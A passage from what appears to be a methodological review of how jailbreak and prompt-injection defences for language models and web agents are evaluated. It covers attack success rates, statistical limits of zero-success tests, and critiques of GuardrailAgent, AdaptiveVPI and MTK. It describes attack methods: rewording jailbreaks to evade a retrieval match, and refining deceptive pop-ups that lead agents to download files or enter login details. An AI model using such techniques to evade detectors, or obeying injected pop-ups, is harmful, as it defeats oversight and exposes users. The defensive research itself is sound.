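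A fair comparison at one threshold can still miss a steep trade-off at nearby thresholds. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting detection against false positives over the whole range of thresholds, much as the tests of CAD varied the weight on reworded attacks. A second curve should show the attack success rate against the attacker's budget. If doubling the number of search steps still raises the rate, the search stopped too early. GuardT2I's adaptive test failed this check because the attack success rate was still rising.

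A real attacker can also try several attacks on the same request and keep whichever works. Let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $x$ and 0 if it fails. The rate to report for $n$ requests is then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{a}\, s(a,x)$$

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, with 10 requests in common. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 50 requests. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attack, so if the adaptive attack does worse than the static one, its search is faulty.

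### What no successes in 300 attempts proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

A defence with a perfect score could therefore still fail once in every hundred attempts. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successful attack.

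A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Attempts are seldom independent. If the tester's 300 prompts are 30 attacks, each written in ten slightly different wordings, the ten versions of an attack will tend to fail together. At worst, the test is only as informative as 30 independent attempts, which leaves a success rate of up to 9.5% plausible.

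Dependence between attempts also changes the attacker's chance of success. If half of all forbidden requests never work and the other half work 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but the chance of success within 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request falls from 63% to 43%. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't help. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%, but closing accounts after suspicious prompts may keep the chance well below that.

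Both calculations also assume that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it doesn't choose at random. If 300 prompts from a fixed list all fail to break the defence, that puts no limit on what a search could find.

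### GuardrailAgent: an attack on one step of the defence

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that stores about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and summaries of 30 papers on attack strategies. A language model agent blocks a new prompt if it closely resembles a stored one (the retrieval step) or follows one of the summarised strategies. A second agent compares the chat model's answer with about 900 stored answers to earlier jailbreaks. When it catches an attack that the first agent missed, the defence adds the prompt to its store. In a test that began with an empty store, this feedback raised the first agent's detection rate from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

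With its full store of summaries, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks against ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, compared with 72.0% for the guard model Llama Guard 4. But GuardrailAgent also had a higher false positive rate, flagging 1.6% of 1,000 benign prompts compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 might have caught more jailbreaks if its threshold had been set to flag more prompts. The stored summaries also cover at least four of the ten kinds of attack in the test, so the attack families were not held out.

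The benign prompts were mostly easy, since ChatGPT wrote them to be legal and harmless. GuardrailAgent still blocked a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, because it resembled a stored "jailbreak" that was itself a request for a travel itinerary. GuardrailAgent had evidently stored harmless prompts from a public collection as attacks.

For an adaptive test, Chang and colleagues had a language model reword each of 1,440 jailbreak prompts until the retrieval step no longer matched it with a stored prompt, or until 20 rounds had passed.

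| Prompts | Passed the retrieval step | Passed the whole input check | Jailbroke the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Reworded | 16.1% | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The reworded prompts succeeded less than a third as often as the originals. Chang and colleagues plausibly suggest that avoiding similarity to known jailbreaks removes some of what makes a jailbreak work. The result mainly shows that the attack was weak, though they also take it as a sign of robustness.

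The search was designed only to get past retrieval, and it stopped as soon as retrieval found no match. It was not scored on avoiding the strategy summaries, passing the check on the answer or drawing out a harmful reply. About 99 of the original prompts passed the whole input check, but only 48 passed after rewording, so the rewording made at least 50 prompts fail a check they had already passed.

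A real attacker would have kept those originals. If a request counts as lost when either version works, the attacker's success rate is at least 4.9%, and up to 6.3% if the two versions succeed on different requests. Even these figures assume an attacker who never aims at the final result. An attacker who optimised against the whole system would judge each attempt by whether a harmful answer reached the user, and could accept slightly less similarity to get a prompt that still worked. This test doesn't show how often that attacker would succeed.

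### A benchmark that refines the attack for each defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that puts misleading pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. The attacks try to make the agent download a file, enter login details or grant a permission, and they count as successful only if the agent does so before the defence intervenes. The attacker knows how each defence works but not its numerical parameters. A program refines each page separately for each defence, with at most ten tries.

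Some agents in the test see only screenshots, and others also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against some of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed attack | Refined attack | Screenshots and page elements, fixed attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
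| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| ICD | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

SnapGuard looked by far the best against the fixed attack, but nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the page was. It was detecting the look of the test pages more than the deception, so most of its advantage disappeared when the pages changed.

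Refining the attack made little difference against most defences because the fixed attack already succeeded at least 87% of the time in 16 of the 21 combinations of defence and agent. Several of the same defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, where the text stated the malicious task openly. The average success rate of about 92% for refined attacks is therefore due more to a new family of attacks than to adaptation.

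Pages refined against one agent also worked, unchanged, against two other models behind the same defences, succeeding between 84% and 95% of the time on average. Limiting the number of queries gives less protection if attackers can refine their pages on another agent.

AdaptiveVPI also tests a tailored defence, the detector WARD-2B retrained on the paper's own attack pages. The attack's success rate fell to zero for both kinds of agent. But when Zhang and colleagues showed the detector the same pop-ups with a legitimate notice and no malicious link, its false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that see only screenshots, and to 76.7% for the others. On harmless pop-ups from the older benchmark, it rose from zero to more than 40%. The detector seems to have learnt to block pop-ups in general. Even its perfect score was on attacks like those in its training data, and Zhang and colleagues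 apparently did not refine those attacks against the retrained version.

An easier benign test would have given far less warning. On clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner, none of the original detectors raised an alarm in 60 runs. If those runs were independent, a false positive rate of up to 4.9% would be plausible. But the runs covered only 20 pages, three times each. If repeated runs always gave the same result, the limit would be about 14%. DeAction, however, which checks each action against the user's task, raised false alarms in 43 of the 60 runs for agents that see page elements.

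### MTK: adaptive attacks and hard negatives in one study

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested jailbreak detectors for both kinds of failure. At every layer of the chat model, their own detector, MTK, ranks 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. Benign prompts tend to stay close to other benign prompts across layers, while jailbreaks drift between the two groups. A simple anomaly detector, trained only on benign prompts, flags unusual sequences of these averages.

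Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 ordinary benign prompts, which is only ten prompts. In the adaptive tests, the detectors actually flagged between 3% and 9% of benign prompts. The attacker sought both a harmful answer and a low chance of detection. The table shows the share of attack prompts each detector caught and the estimated share that both jailbroke the model and went undetected.

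| Detector | Caught, Llama 2 | Succeeded undetected | Caught, Vicuna | Succeeded undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

MTK did much better than the others, but the comparison favours it. The attacks on at least three of the rival detectors worked directly on the detector's own score. MTK's ranking has no gradient to follow, so the attacks on it had to use distances between prompts instead. Carlini and colleagues advise adding gradient-free attacks in such cases, because a defence may only be hiding the direction in which an attacker should search. This effect could partly explain MTK's low rates.

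The figures for undetected success are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the share of prompts that jailbroke the model by the share that escaped detection, which for MTK on Llama 2 is 72% times 24%, or about 17%. Multiplying the shares is correct only if jailbreaking the model and escaping detection are independent. Depending on how they overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 24%.

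The number of prompts may also be small. The paper describes a test set of 500 attack prompts, but Zhang and colleagues ran the attack behind the Llama 2 result at nine settings, and every detection rate matches a whole number out of 21, which suggests they may have used only 21 prompts per setting. If MTK caught 16 of 21 prompts, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 92%.

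The hard negatives came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. With thresholds still set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detectors varied widely in how many of the OR-Bench prompts they flagged.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
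| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

SelfDefend and MTK would look almost equally good in a test without hard negatives. But the jailbreaks in this comparison were ordinary GCG attacks that did not adapt to the detector. On Llama 2, the adaptive attack lowered MTK's detection rate from 95% to 76%. The paper's abstract instead compares the 95% with the 85% from Vicuna, which makes the drop look smaller.

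Another odd result is that MTK flagged hard negatives less often than ordinary prompts. The hard negatives came from OR-Bench, as did a quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts, so it already had similar examples to compare them with. Training the other detectors on OR-Bench prompts helped some of them. SelfDefend's false alarms fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection. SaP's false alarms fell from 3% to 1%, but its detection of jailbreaks also fell, from 73% to 41%. Testing on hard negatives from a collection that no detector had used, such as XSTest, would show whether MTK recognises harmless intent or just the style of OR-Bench.
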